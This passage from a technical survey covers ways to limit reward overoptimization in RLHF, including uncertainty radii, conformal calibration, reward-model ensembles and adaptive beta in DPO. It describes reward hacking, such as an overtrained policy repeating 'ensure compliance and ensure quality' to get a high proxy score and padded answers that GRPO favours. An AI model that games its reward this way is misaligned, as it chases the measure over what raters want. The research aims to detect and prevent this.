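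If the true weights are in the ellipsoid, the chosen policy's true advantage falls short of any other policy π's by at most 2δ · h(π). This is because the chosen policy's true advantage is at least its worst case, which is at least π's worst case, which is at most 2δ · h(π) below π's true advantage. Against a policy that always writes A, the shortfall is at most 0.28. If C had been the good response, the limit would have been 6.3, which is useless when the rewards differ by only a few points. The data therefore have to include the good responses, though not every kind of response.

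The formula also gives a much larger radius than the example needs. If score differences can reach 3, κ is 0.045, and with c set to 1, reducing δ to 0.20 takes about 60,000 comparisons. Under the usual large-sample approximation it takes about a thousand, but only four of those would include C, so the approximation isn't reliable either. Once δ exceeds 0.224, only 12% above the ideal value, the pessimistic policy is the reference model itself and the whole gain is lost. By contrast, a radius of 0.10 still gives a true reward of 0.92, even though it is too small to contain the truth.

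At a realistic size, the formula gives no useful limit unless c is well below 1. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, δ is about 4.5 times c, so the set otherwise allows a typical error larger than any score difference the developer thought possible.

### Concentration bounds and certificates

Robust optimization has the same trouble outside RLHF. The traditional radius comes from a concentration bound, a theorem that limits how far a random sample is likely to lie from the distribution that produced it. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives the standard version for Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For a large enough sample of N outcomes in m dimensions,

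δ = (log(c₁/α) / (c₂N))^(1/max(m, 2))

where c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how heavy the distribution's tails are. In two dimensions, halving the radius takes four times the data. In ten dimensions it takes about a thousand times. The bound must also hold for every distribution that meets its assumptions, so it makes no use of how easy or hard the actual data turned out to be.

A bound of this kind accounts only for sampling error. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) shows that if refitting on more and more data converges to a distribution at distance Δ from the truth, no valid radius around the fitted model can shrink below Δ. A radius proportional to 1/√n will therefore eventually exclude the true reward if raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula or the features can't express what they care about.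 In that case, a developer with a very large dataset would trust the reward model too much.

Zhou and colleagues use a more practical rule in their experiments. Solving the robust problem yields a certificate, a cost that the decision should not exceed on average. They try radii in increasing order, compare each certificate with the actual costs in 50 held-out batches of 10 outcomes, and keep the smallest radius at which at least 90% of the batches cost no more than the certificate. They also record the average cost on those batches but don't use it to choose the radius. The chosen radius can be smaller than one required to contain the whole true distribution, because the certificate only has to hold for one decision, but the check doesn't test other decisions.

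The main alternative is to pick whichever radius performs best. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) does this by cross-validation, which solves the problem at each candidate radius with part of the data left out, measures the cost on that part, and keeps the radius with the lowest average cost. In RLHF, this amounts to the search for a peak described in the previous section. The certificate rule also needs a judge, since somebody has to score the policy's responses to check whether the certificate held.

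Containing the truth and performing well are different goals. An inequality in Guo's paper makes the trade-off explicit. If costs change by at most L per unit of distance, regret never exceeds B, and the set misses the truth with probability η, then

expected regret ≤ 2L · (average radius) + B · η

If L = B = 1, a radius of 0.2 that misses 5% of the time gives a limit of 0.45, while a radius of 0.1 that misses 20% of the time gives 0.40. This calculation gives no reason to prefer 95% coverage. The results of Guo's experiments on inventory and investment problems are in line with this. Calibrated sets could make decisions more reliable, but they didn't consistently have smaller radii or lead to better decisions.

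Still, ignoring coverage altogether can lead to large losses. In a second paper, *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a network to set the radius for a portfolio of 20 shares from day to day. The target was 90% coverage, but the training also rewarded returns and small radii, and actual coverage was 76%. The portfolio returned 26.3% a year, slightly less than the 27.5% from a larger fixed radius. When Guo removed the calibration term from training, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

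### Radii that developers still choose by trial

Work on preference optimization has adopted the ambiguity sets of robust optimization more readily than its rules for choosing a radius. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) defines its set by total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of δ, training can move up to a share δ of each batch's weight onto the examples that the model fits worst. In a batch of ten examples with δ = 0.2, the worst-fitted example's weight can rise from 0.1 to 0.3 while the weights of the two best-fitted examples drop to zero. At δ = 1, training considers only the worst-fitted example in each batch.

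Mandal and colleagues tried six radii (δ) from 0.1 to 1.0. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 400,000 comparisons, both as a reward model and with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and treats β · log(π/π_ref) as the score to fit. The reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark was 72.3% with ordinary training, 72.9% at δ = 0.2 and 61.0% at δ = 0.4. The gain at 0.2 is about the size of the standard errors, while the loss at 0.4 is far larger. For DPO, the best radius was 1.0 on data like the training set, 0.8 on one unfamiliar dataset and 0.4 on another. No statistical formula based on 400,000 comparisons could have produced all of these radii. The best radius depends on how far future prompts will differ from the training prompts, and the training sample doesn't contain that information.

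Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, leave the prompts and responses alone and doubt only the preferences. For each pair, they start from an estimated probability q that raters prefer the first response, and allow any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ δ

This is a chi-squared set, and its worst case has a closed form. Training replaces q with q − √(δq(1 − q)) if the policy currently favours the first response and with q + √(δq(1 − q)) if it favours the second, keeping the result between 0 and 1. For q = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the square root is about 0.145, so the policy trains as though raters preferred the first response 55.5% of the time if it already favours that response, and 84.5% of the time if it favours the second.

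The best policy for this pair has a preference of 55.5% instead of 70%. If δ exceeds 0.19, the lower limit drops below one half and the best policy has no preference. Setting δ = 0.1 discards every pair on which raters agree less than about 65% of the time and weakens the preference on the rest.

Kim and colleagues treat δ as a hyperparameter, but their set can be read as a confidence interval, which would determine δ. If q comes from k independent votes, its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/k), so the set extends √(δk) standard errors on either side of q. A 95% interval requires δ = 3.84/k, which is 0.77 for five votes and 0.1 for 38. In one experiment they asked a language model to judge each pair ten times and set δ to 0.1, which corresponds to one standard error. A radius derived from the number of votes would allow for chance variation in the votes but not for a judge that is consistently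 wrong. Kim and colleagues consider consistent errors the main problem, because collecting more data doesn't remove them.

The sweep covered radii of 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1 on a model trained with artificially flipped preferences. According to the reward model used for scoring, the smallest radius did best without flips, winning 32.6% of comparisons against 29.8% for ordinary DPO. With a 30% flip rate, ordinary DPO beat all three. With a 60% flip rate, the largest radius won, at 24.1% against 21.8%. That last result is weaker evidence for robustness than it appears, because most of the preferences are wrong at that flip rate, so any method that learns less from them should do better.

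### From prediction sets to plausible rewards

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a radius that follows from data and a confidence level. It uses conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about how accurate a model is. Conformal prediction checks the model on examples held back from training, finds how large its errors usually are, and allows for errors of that size on the next example. Developers can observe which response a rater prefers but not the reward behind the choice, so LatentCP-DPO has to draw conclusions about the reward from the preferences.

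1. Split the labelled comparisons into a pilot set and a calibration set. Train a pilot policy on the first with ordinary DPO.
2. For each calibration comparison, compute −log of the probability that the pilot gave to the rater's actual choice. A high score means that the choice was a surprise.
3. Choose a miss rate γ, sort the n scores, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, as the threshold. With 1,500 comparisons and γ = 0.05, that is the 1,426th.
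4. For a new pair, form a prediction set from the outcomes whose scores don't exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 1.2, an outcome needs a pilot probability of at least 30%. A pair that the pilot rates 80 to 20 keeps one outcome, and a pair rated 60 to 40 keeps both.
5. Choose a second, larger miss rate α. Count a reward difference as plausible if, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater's choice would fall in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − γ/α.

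With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.05, γ/α is 1/6. If the prediction set contains only the first response, the plausible reward differences are those under which raters prefer that response at least 5/6 of the time, so its reward must exceed the second's by at least log 5, or about 1.61. If the set contains both responses, every difference is plausible.

By the coverage theorem, the true reward difference lies outside this set with probability at most α. Whenever the true difference is outside, the rater's choice misses the prediction set with probability greater than γ/α. But the choice misses only γ of the time overall, so the true difference can be outside at most γ/(γ/α) = α of the time. If raters depart from the Bradley–Terry formula by an average total variation Δ, the limit rises to α(1 + Δ/γ). In the example, a departure of 0.05 doubles the limit from 30% to 60%.

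The last step trains a new policy on prompts and responses without labels, maximising its expected log-likelihood under the worst plausible preferences. Let z be the policy's own score lead for the first response. When the prediction set holds only that response, the objective is

log σ(z) − (γ/α) · max(z, 0)

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. It peaks when the policy expresses a preference of 1 − γ/α, or 83% in the example. Ordinary DPO with a single label would keep pushing towards 100%. When the set holds both responses, the objective peaks at no preference.

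In their language model experiments, Liu and colleagues used rankings of six responses, which have 720 possible orders, and replaced Bradley–Terry with its extension to rankings, the Plackett–Luce model. They trained Qwen3-8B on the Nectar dataset, using 3,000 prompts for the pilot, 1,500 for calibration and 3,000 unlabeled prompts for the final policy. The policy's implied rewards ordered pairs of responses correctly 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO. At the same requested coverage, its prediction sets were 2.78% smaller on average. Both improvements are small, and both measures concern rankings of responses already in the dataset.

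These runs used α = 0.30 and γ = 0.20, so the guarantee allows the plausible set to miss the truth up to 30% of the time. Because γ/α is 2/3, a ranking model counts as plausible if it puts at least a third of its probability on the prediction set. With pairs instead of rankings, these values would prevent any learning, because the objective is highest at no preference whenever γ/α is at least 1/2.

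Calibration did help in an artificial task where Liu and colleagues knew the true rewards. Replacing the calibrated set with every possible distribution over rankings gave higher regret at every sample size. But regret under the calibrated set also levelled off above zero, and they prove that this can happen however many unlabelled prompts the final stage uses. For pairs, with γ below α/2, there are cases in which regret is at least a constant times

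D/n_opt + (1 − 2γ/α)² · (γ + 1/n_cal)

where D measures the complexity of the policy class, n_opt counts the unlabelled prompts and n_cal the calibration comparisons. More prompts shrink the first term only. The second depends on how often the prediction sets are wrong and how firmly they steer the policy. A smaller γ makes them wrong less often but also larger, so that they say less about each pair.

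A developer therefore still has to choose α and γ, and LatentCP-DPO keeps β as a third parameter. The method's advantage is that α and γ have stated meanings, unlike a radius chosen by a sweep.

### Intervals that reweight training

Conformal prediction can also work on the scores themselves when raters give numerical ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) trains a reward model to predict quantiles of each response's rating, meaning the scores that the true rating should fall below 10% of the time, 20% of the time, and so on, and uses the median as the reward. Held-out ratings then determine how many neighbouring quantile bands an interval must span to contain the true rating 90% of the time. The interval's width varies by response, and the method needs only one reward model, whereas estimating uncertainty from an ensemble's variance takes several.

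The width then controls how strongly each response influences training. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Pan and colleagues convert the width into a noise variance v for each response. They subtract the average v from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the real variation s², then multiply each response's influence by s²/(s² + v).

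The problem appears in an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good short answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20, with a group mean of 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If v is 40 for the padded answer and 1 for the others, reweighting reduces the padded answer's advantage to about +0.87, but the good answer's becomes about −0.17. Reweighting can't change the sign of any advantage, because the weights are always positive and the mean is still the plain average. Training therefore still favours the padded answer, though less strongly.

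The conversion from width to noise also implicitly sets the level of distrust. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the full width by 1.645, which doubles the standard deviation and quadruples v. The coverage guarantee applies to the interval, so it doesn't justify this particular amount of distrust.

Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three datasets, scoring only the half of the test responses it was most certain about. Its predictions explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best competing methods. Its interval widths are therefore informative on ordinary test data. The abstract also reports less reward hacking, but Pan and colleagues didn't train a policy in their experiments and leave that to future work. They also warn that a large shift during policy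 training could make the intervals unreliable.

### When the policy leaves the calibration data

That warning concerns exchangeability, the central assumption of every conformal guarantee. It means that the calibration examples and the new example could swap places without changing their joint probability. The assumption holds if a developer draws prompts at random from one pool and has the same model answer all of them. Once training has changed the policy, its responses come from a different distribution, on which the intervals have not been checked.

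The three-response example shows the size of the effect. The reward model's errors are 0 on A, 0.1 on B and 3.0 on C. On the reference model's responses, an interval of ±0.1 contains the true reward 99.8% of the time, so it passes a calibration test at 99%. At β = 0.2, the policy produces C 33% of the time and coverage drops to 67%. At β = 0.1, coverage is about 1%. The calibration was correct for the reference model's responses, but training made C, the only response the interval misses, much more likely.

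Pessimistic maximum likelihood addresses this problem, since its guarantee doesn't require the policy's responses to resemble the data. The factor h(π) penalizes the policy for every departure from the data. But the penalty is right only if the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, so that what the raters' comparisons show about common responses carries over to rare ones. Liu and colleagues' limit on regret depends on a similar factor, which is the largest ratio, among the policies considered, of the reward error on a policy's responses to the reward error on the comparison data. A ratio of 100 makes the limit 100 times weaker, and nobody can compute the ratio without knowing the true reward.

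Another option is to correct for the shift with weighted conformal prediction, one of the variants Guo mentions for changing distributions. It weights each calibration example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. RLHF is unusually well suited to this method because the developer can calculate that ratio, π/π_ref, exactly. In the example at β = 0.2, each calibration response of type C would count 164 times. The 90% interval would then widen to ±3.0, which restores coverage. But if the same width applies to all responses, the interval is too wide to separate A from B.

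The correction also needs calibration examples of the kinds of responses the policy now writes, and a sample from the reference model can miss rare ones like C. As a rule of thumb, the number of samples needed for reweighting grows like the exponential of the KL divergence. By that measure, 1,500 examples are enough for a drift of about 7 nats, and 20 nats would take several hundred million.

Adaptive versions of conformal prediction don't need the ratio. They widen the interval after each miss and narrow it after a run of successes, which requires fresh ratings of the policy's new responses. Pan and colleagues propose this kind of online calibration as future work. It would keep the intervals calibrated, but the developer would have to pay for ratings throughout training, and the statistical approach was appealing because the original comparisons would be enough.

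Another option is to keep the original data and let the radius grow with distance from them. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) treats a related problem, in which a seller's price changes the demand the seller is trying to predict. Its valid radius adds the usual allowance for sampling error to a term proportional to the greatest distance between any price the seller might choose and the nearest price already tried. More data at the old prices doesn't reduce this second term. In the reward model setting, policies correspond to prices and drift corresponds to that distance. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's regret method ties its radius to measured drift. The comparisons that trained the reward model can be used to estimate the sampling term, but not the rate at which reward error grows with distance, because raters only compared responses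 from policies close to the reference model.

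## Penalising responses on which the reward is uncertain

A reward model can be accurate on most of what a policy writes and badly wrong on the rest, but a single KL coefficient β can't treat the two differently. In the ideal solution, a response's probability depends only on its probability under the reference model and its proxy reward. Suppose two responses are equally rare under the reference model and have the same proxy reward, but the reward model overrates one of them. The policy writes both equally often at every β. A β large enough to suppress the overrated response also suppresses the good one, even though the reward model scored the good one correctly.

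The KL penalty can also act too late. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, point out that the penalty on a sampled response is β · log(π/π_ref), which is small or even negative if the policy isn't yet much more likely than the reference model to produce that response. A bad response with an inflated score is therefore barely penalised until training has made it more likely, whereas an uncertainty penalty applies the first time the policy samples it.

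A reward model's errors can be large. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) describes an overtrained policy that, when asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, repeated phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality" to the end of its response. The proxy reward was 7.1, while the gold reward was −0.9. If developers had a measure of the reward model's uncertainty about such text, they could discount that score without restraining the policy on other responses.

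### Three rules for combining reward models

The usual measure is disagreement between reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several models on the same preferences and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean score
- the minimum score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose ten reward models score a suspect response, with eight giving it 2 and two giving it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the minimum is −1. The variance is 1.44, so the third rule gives 0.68 at λ = 0.5.

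Using the mean of the ensemble's scores applies no penalty for uncertainty, and one model that greatly overrates a response can still raise the mean. Using the minimum prevents the response from being overrated as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. The minimum has no λ to tune, but the size of the ensemble implicitly sets how pessimistic it is, because the minimum falls as developers add models. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

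Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They ran the experiments both with the original labels and with 25% of them flipped, because human raters typically agree only 60–75% of the time. Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed only in the random seed that set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues used best-of-n with n up to 12,500 (a drift of 8.4 nats) and PPO for 3,000 steps.

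For best-of-n with reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Of the ensemble methods, only the mean overoptimised, and only with noisy labels. Most of the improvement came from having several models, not from penalising their disagreement. With noisy labels, responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by a single model in 57.8% of comparisons, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The differences between these three rates are smaller than the variation between single models.

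Pessimism made more difference under PPO. With reward models of 7 million parameters and noisy labels, policies trained with the variance penalty beat single-model policies 59.0% of the time, while policies trained on the mean score did so 50.8% of the time. With 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 63.1% and 56.2%. During training on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5 times, so the policy was moving towards responses on which the models disagreed. With the variance penalty at λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%.

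Neither pessimistic rule alone fully prevented overoptimization under PPO, but adding a small drift penalty of β = 0.01 did. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. This twentyfold difference is good evidence that a global setting applies too much distrust where the reward is reliable, since the policy could drift much more freely once a separate penalty covered the responses on which the reward models disagreed.

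Developers couldn't have obtained the same result by picking the best single model in advance, because validation loss didn't predict which models would resist overoptimization. The model with the highest loss didn't overoptimize at all.

Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for their main best-of-n results because it gave the highest gold score. They found that most reasonable values worked well, and suggest that developers may not need to tune λ at all. However, they could see this only because they had a gold model to score the responses selected with each value.

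### Deriving λ from an adversary

Hahami and colleagues try to replace this search with a derivation. They treat a response's reward as a random quantity with distribution p, which might give equal weight to each model in an ensemble. An imagined adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the reward look low, but pays a price of β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

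r̃ = minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The solution uses the same rearrangement as the best policy under a drift penalty. Let Q* be the distribution obtained by multiplying p(r) by exp(−r/β) and dividing by the total, C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]. The quantity to minimise then equals β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log C, which is lowest when Q = Q*:

r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For the suspect response at β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low-scoring models from 20% to 83%. This lowers the average score to −0.50, but the penalty for changing the weights adds 0.93, so the effective reward is 0.43.

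All three ensemble rules follow from this formula. As β grows, changing p becomes too expensive and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β falls towards zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

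This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) from the first section. The suspect response's scores are far from normally distributed, and the table shows how much that matters.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact effective reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.60 | −1.48 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

At β = 1 the normal formula is too lenient, because it doesn't allow for the long lower tail that the two low scores create. At low β it is far too harsh. Below β = 0.3 it scores the response below −1, the lowest score from any of the ten models. At β = 0.25, a response that every model scored at −1.2 would rank above the suspect response, even though all ten models score the suspect response higher.

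Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the normal formula can fall below every member's score. They still recommend it for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five members, its relative error is √(2/4), or about 71%, if the scores are normal. Reducing that to 10% would take 201 members. Because of this noise, a policy trained to avoid measured variance will also favour responses on which the five models agree by chance.

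Setting the adversary's penalty coefficient equal to the policy's β is also a simplifying assumption. Hahami and colleagues allow a coefficient of cβ, which makes λ equal to 1/(2cβ), but then the developer has to choose c instead of λ. The value of c can matter a great deal. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs with β = 0.01, setting c = 1 would give λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used. Tying λ to β also means that a developer who raises β out of distrust automatically lowers λ. This might be reasonable if one kind of caution can replace the other, but the derivation doesn't establish how much of one is needed to replace the other.

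Even the sign of the correction depends on an assumption. From a Bayesian starting point, Hahami and colleagues derive β · log E_p[exp(r/β)], which rewards uncertainty instead of penalising it. At β = 1, the suspect response would get 1.79, more than its mean of 1.4. A developer who fully believed p and wanted the highest expected true reward would use the mean, since the variance doesn't affect it. Pessimism makes sense if bad surprises do more harm than good ones do good, or if p overestimates the reward of the responses that training selects. In RLHF the second reason is usually the important one, although an ensemble's variance can't correct an error that all its members share.

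### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Running five full reward models during training takes a lot of memory and computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces both by freezing a network and training only small matrices added to its weights. Zhai and colleagues trained five sets of these matrices on one reward model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this meant training 1.25% of the total parameters.

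Adapters on the same frozen network tend to produce scores that are too similar, so Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that encourages the adapters to differ. With this term, uncertainty rose gradually as the policy drifted, rather than rising quickly over the first 50 nats and making it hard to tell good responses from overoptimised ones at 50 to 100 nats. Their penalty is a coefficient times the standard deviation of the scores, measured relative to its running average, and they keep a separate KL penalty. The resulting policies got higher gold-model scores than policies trained with ordinary RLHF on both summarisation and question answering. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can still be too large for good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

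Yang and colleagues need only one adapter because they use a Laplace approximation, which measures how quickly the fit to the preference data worsens as the adapter's weights move away from their trained values. If the data barely constrain some combination of weights, many values remain plausible, and responses whose scores depend on that combination get a high variance. This gives each response's reward a normal distribution, so the formula μ − σ²/(2β) applies without the errors in the table.

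They tried subtracting either k times the standard deviation or k times the variance. The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, so its k doesn't need to change if a developer rescales the scores, whereas the k for the variance has to halve when the scores double. In best-of-n tests with the same gold model that Coste and colleagues used, the two penalties performed similarly and both reduced overoptimization. Combining the Laplace estimates with an ensemble improved the results further. The combined penalty assumes that the members' errors are independent, so with five equally uncertain members the variance term is a fifth as large as for one. It also leaves out disagreement between the members' average scores, which Coste and colleagues' rule penalises.

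Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use only the reward model's last layer, whose outputs form the embedding e. They draw an ellipsoid of plausible weights similar to the one in the previous section, again with radius δ. The uncertainty about a response's reward is

u(x, y) = δ · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

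where M adds up eeᵀ over all the responses in the preference data, plus a small term that keeps the inverse stable. It is large when e points in a direction that few training responses shared. The developer computes M⁻¹ once, so each new response adds little cost. In tests with a gold model of 13 billion parameters, this estimate tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards better than an ensemble of three smaller reward models with a similar total size.

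However, Zhang and colleagues argue against subtracting this uncertainty from each response separately. Suppose it's unclear whether raters prefer a formal or a casual tone, so the reward model's weight on formality could be anything from −1 to 1. A formal response has a feature value of 1 and a casual one has −1. Assuming the worst case for each response separately subtracts 1 from both rewards, but no single weight lowers both. A policy that writes each half the time earns an average of 0 from this feature, whatever the weight is.

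Their method, AdvPO, therefore finds the weights that are worst for the policy as a whole, as pessimistic maximum likelihood does. The penalty becomes δ · √(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of acceptable reference responses. Opposite uncertainties can cancel in the average, so this penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties. Subtracting the reference average also removes any uncertainty shared by the two sets of responses.

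In evaluations that combined GPT-4's verdicts with human labels, AdvPO beat a per-response penalty based on the same uncertainty estimate by 67% to 30% on summarisation and by 36% to 24.5% on dialogue. Only AdvPO used the reference responses, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of judging the policy as a whole. On summarisation, AdvPO beat a version of itself without the reference responses by 74% to 17%, so they may account for much of its lead.

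The choice between these estimates may matter less than the reward model they are built on. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compared common ensemble and Bayesian methods on accuracy and calibration, found that the model's size and starting point had the largest effects. Most earlier work had started from generic pretrained models and could have done better with ones already tuned for reward modelling. Pan and colleagues also found that the existing methods they tested, including ensembles and generic conformal intervals, performed inconsistently across datasets, so a developer who changes the reward model or the data can't assume that the old λ still represents the same degree of distrust.

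### Adjusting β for each preference pair

DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no proxy reward to subtract a penalty from. The closest equivalent to distrusting some responses more than others is to vary β across the data.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, base β on the margin M, the difference between the implicit rewards that the policy assigns to the chosen and rejected responses:

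M = β₀ · (log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

For each batch they set

β = β₀ · [1 + α · (average M in the batch − M₀)]

where β₀ is typically 0.1, M₀ is a running average of the margin, and α, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.5, a batch whose average margin is 1 above M₀ gets a β of 0.15. Wu and colleagues use batches because adjusting β for each pair can make training unstable. They also filter out pairs with extreme margins, since a very large margin suggests a pair with little left to teach and a very negative one may indicate a wrong label.

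The rule rests on an experiment with two datasets. In one, the chosen and rejected responses were of similar quality, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. In the other, Wu and colleagues replaced the rejected responses with weaker ones written by a small language model, and a larger β tended to help. They conclude that the model should be updated heavily on close pairs, because they are informative, and cautiously on easy ones.

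*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets β for each preference pair. Its method, ε-DPO, estimates the policies that a slightly lower and a slightly higher β would produce, using β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε). This needs no extra training or model calls, because mixing the outputs of the current policy and the reference model approximates both policies. ε-DPO then compares the log-probability ratio of the chosen to the rejected response at the three values of β. The pair gets the lower β if the ratio falls steadily as β rises, the higher β if the ratio rises steadily, and the current β otherwise. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

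ε-DPO and β-DPO tend to adjust β in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues found that the pairs for which ε-DPO raises β have smaller margins on average than those for which it lowers β, while β-DPO raises β when margins are large. Both approaches can seem sensible partly because β has two effects in the DPO loss. A larger β lets the policy fit a preference with less drift, but it also scales up the gradient. Wu and colleagues raise β to make updates on easy pairs more cautious, whereas Lee and colleagues raise it to strengthen the training signal from confusing pairs.

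Both methods nevertheless improved on a fixed β. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, was 40.3% for ordinary DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 46.4% for ε-DPO. Lee and colleagues took the first two figures from earlier reports. Some of ε-DPO's gain may come from changes in its overall β during training rather than from how it varies β between pairs. Both signals come from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, so they provide no independent evidence about the label. A large margin may mean that the preference is obvious, or that the policy has already learned a rater's mistake.

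## Letting measured drift set the radius during training

Developers can measure how far the policy drifts during training from the kinds of response that raters compared, and enlarge the radius as the drift grows. A radius derived from the preference data stays fixed while the policy drifts, so it is either too small by the end of training or so large at the start that it sacrifices improvement.

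Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a theoretical reason to expect the error to grow as the policy changes. If the network can't represent the true reward exactly, then even with unlimited comparisons of the reference model's responses, the best-fitting reward model favours accuracy on the responses that the reference model produces often. Once the policy has changed, a different reward model would usually fit its responses better, and collecting more comparisons of the reference model's responses wouldn't help to find it.

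They illustrate the problem with a toy task in which the policy picks points on a plane and the reward model has only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of points from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose and then declined. The argument and the toy task support a radius that grows, but they don't establish how fast it should grow or that KL divergence is the right measure of distance.

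Wang, Liu and Blanchet turn the idea into a training method with two parts, which a developer could adopt separately. The first sets the radius according to measured drift. The second uses the radius to limit regret instead of maximising the worst-case reward.

### From a distribution of rewards to a ball around the scores

People disagree about what makes a good response, so Wang and colleagues describe the true reward as a distribution over reward functions, one for each user. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution that is within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward model on every prompt. Because the learned model gives each response a single score, the distance is an average of how far users' scores are from that score.

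The developer can replace this set of distributions with the ball of score vectors from the first section, ‖s − r‖ ≤ δ. A policy's expected reward depends only on the average of the users' rewards, because averaging over users and averaging over responses can happen in either order. If a distribution lies within δ of the proxy scores, its average does too. Conversely, any score vector within δ of the proxy is the average of some distribution in the set, such as the one in which every user has exactly those scores. Two populations with the same average rewards therefore lead to the same policy, even if one is unanimous and the other is split.

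Wang and colleagues also prove that the problem can be solved separately for each prompt if the policy's response distribution can be set freely for each one. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training can only approximate these separate solutions.

### Why limit regret

Robust optimisation usually picks the policy with the best worst case. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, show why this can be too cautious, using the example of a newspaper seller who must order stock before knowing demand. Each newspaper costs 0.1 and sells for 2, and the seller expects demand of about 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The radius of the ambiguity set is also 10.

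| Rule for choosing the order | Papers ordered | Worst-case profit | Best-case profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecast | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| Best worst-case profit | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

Compared with trusting the forecast, maximising the worst-case profit raises it by only 0.21 and lowers the best-case profit by 1.54. Profit is low when demand is low, whatever the seller orders, so a rule based only on the worst case optimises for a situation in which the order matters little. Regret is the difference between the profit from the chosen order and the profit from the best order for the same demand, so it excludes losses that no order could have avoided.

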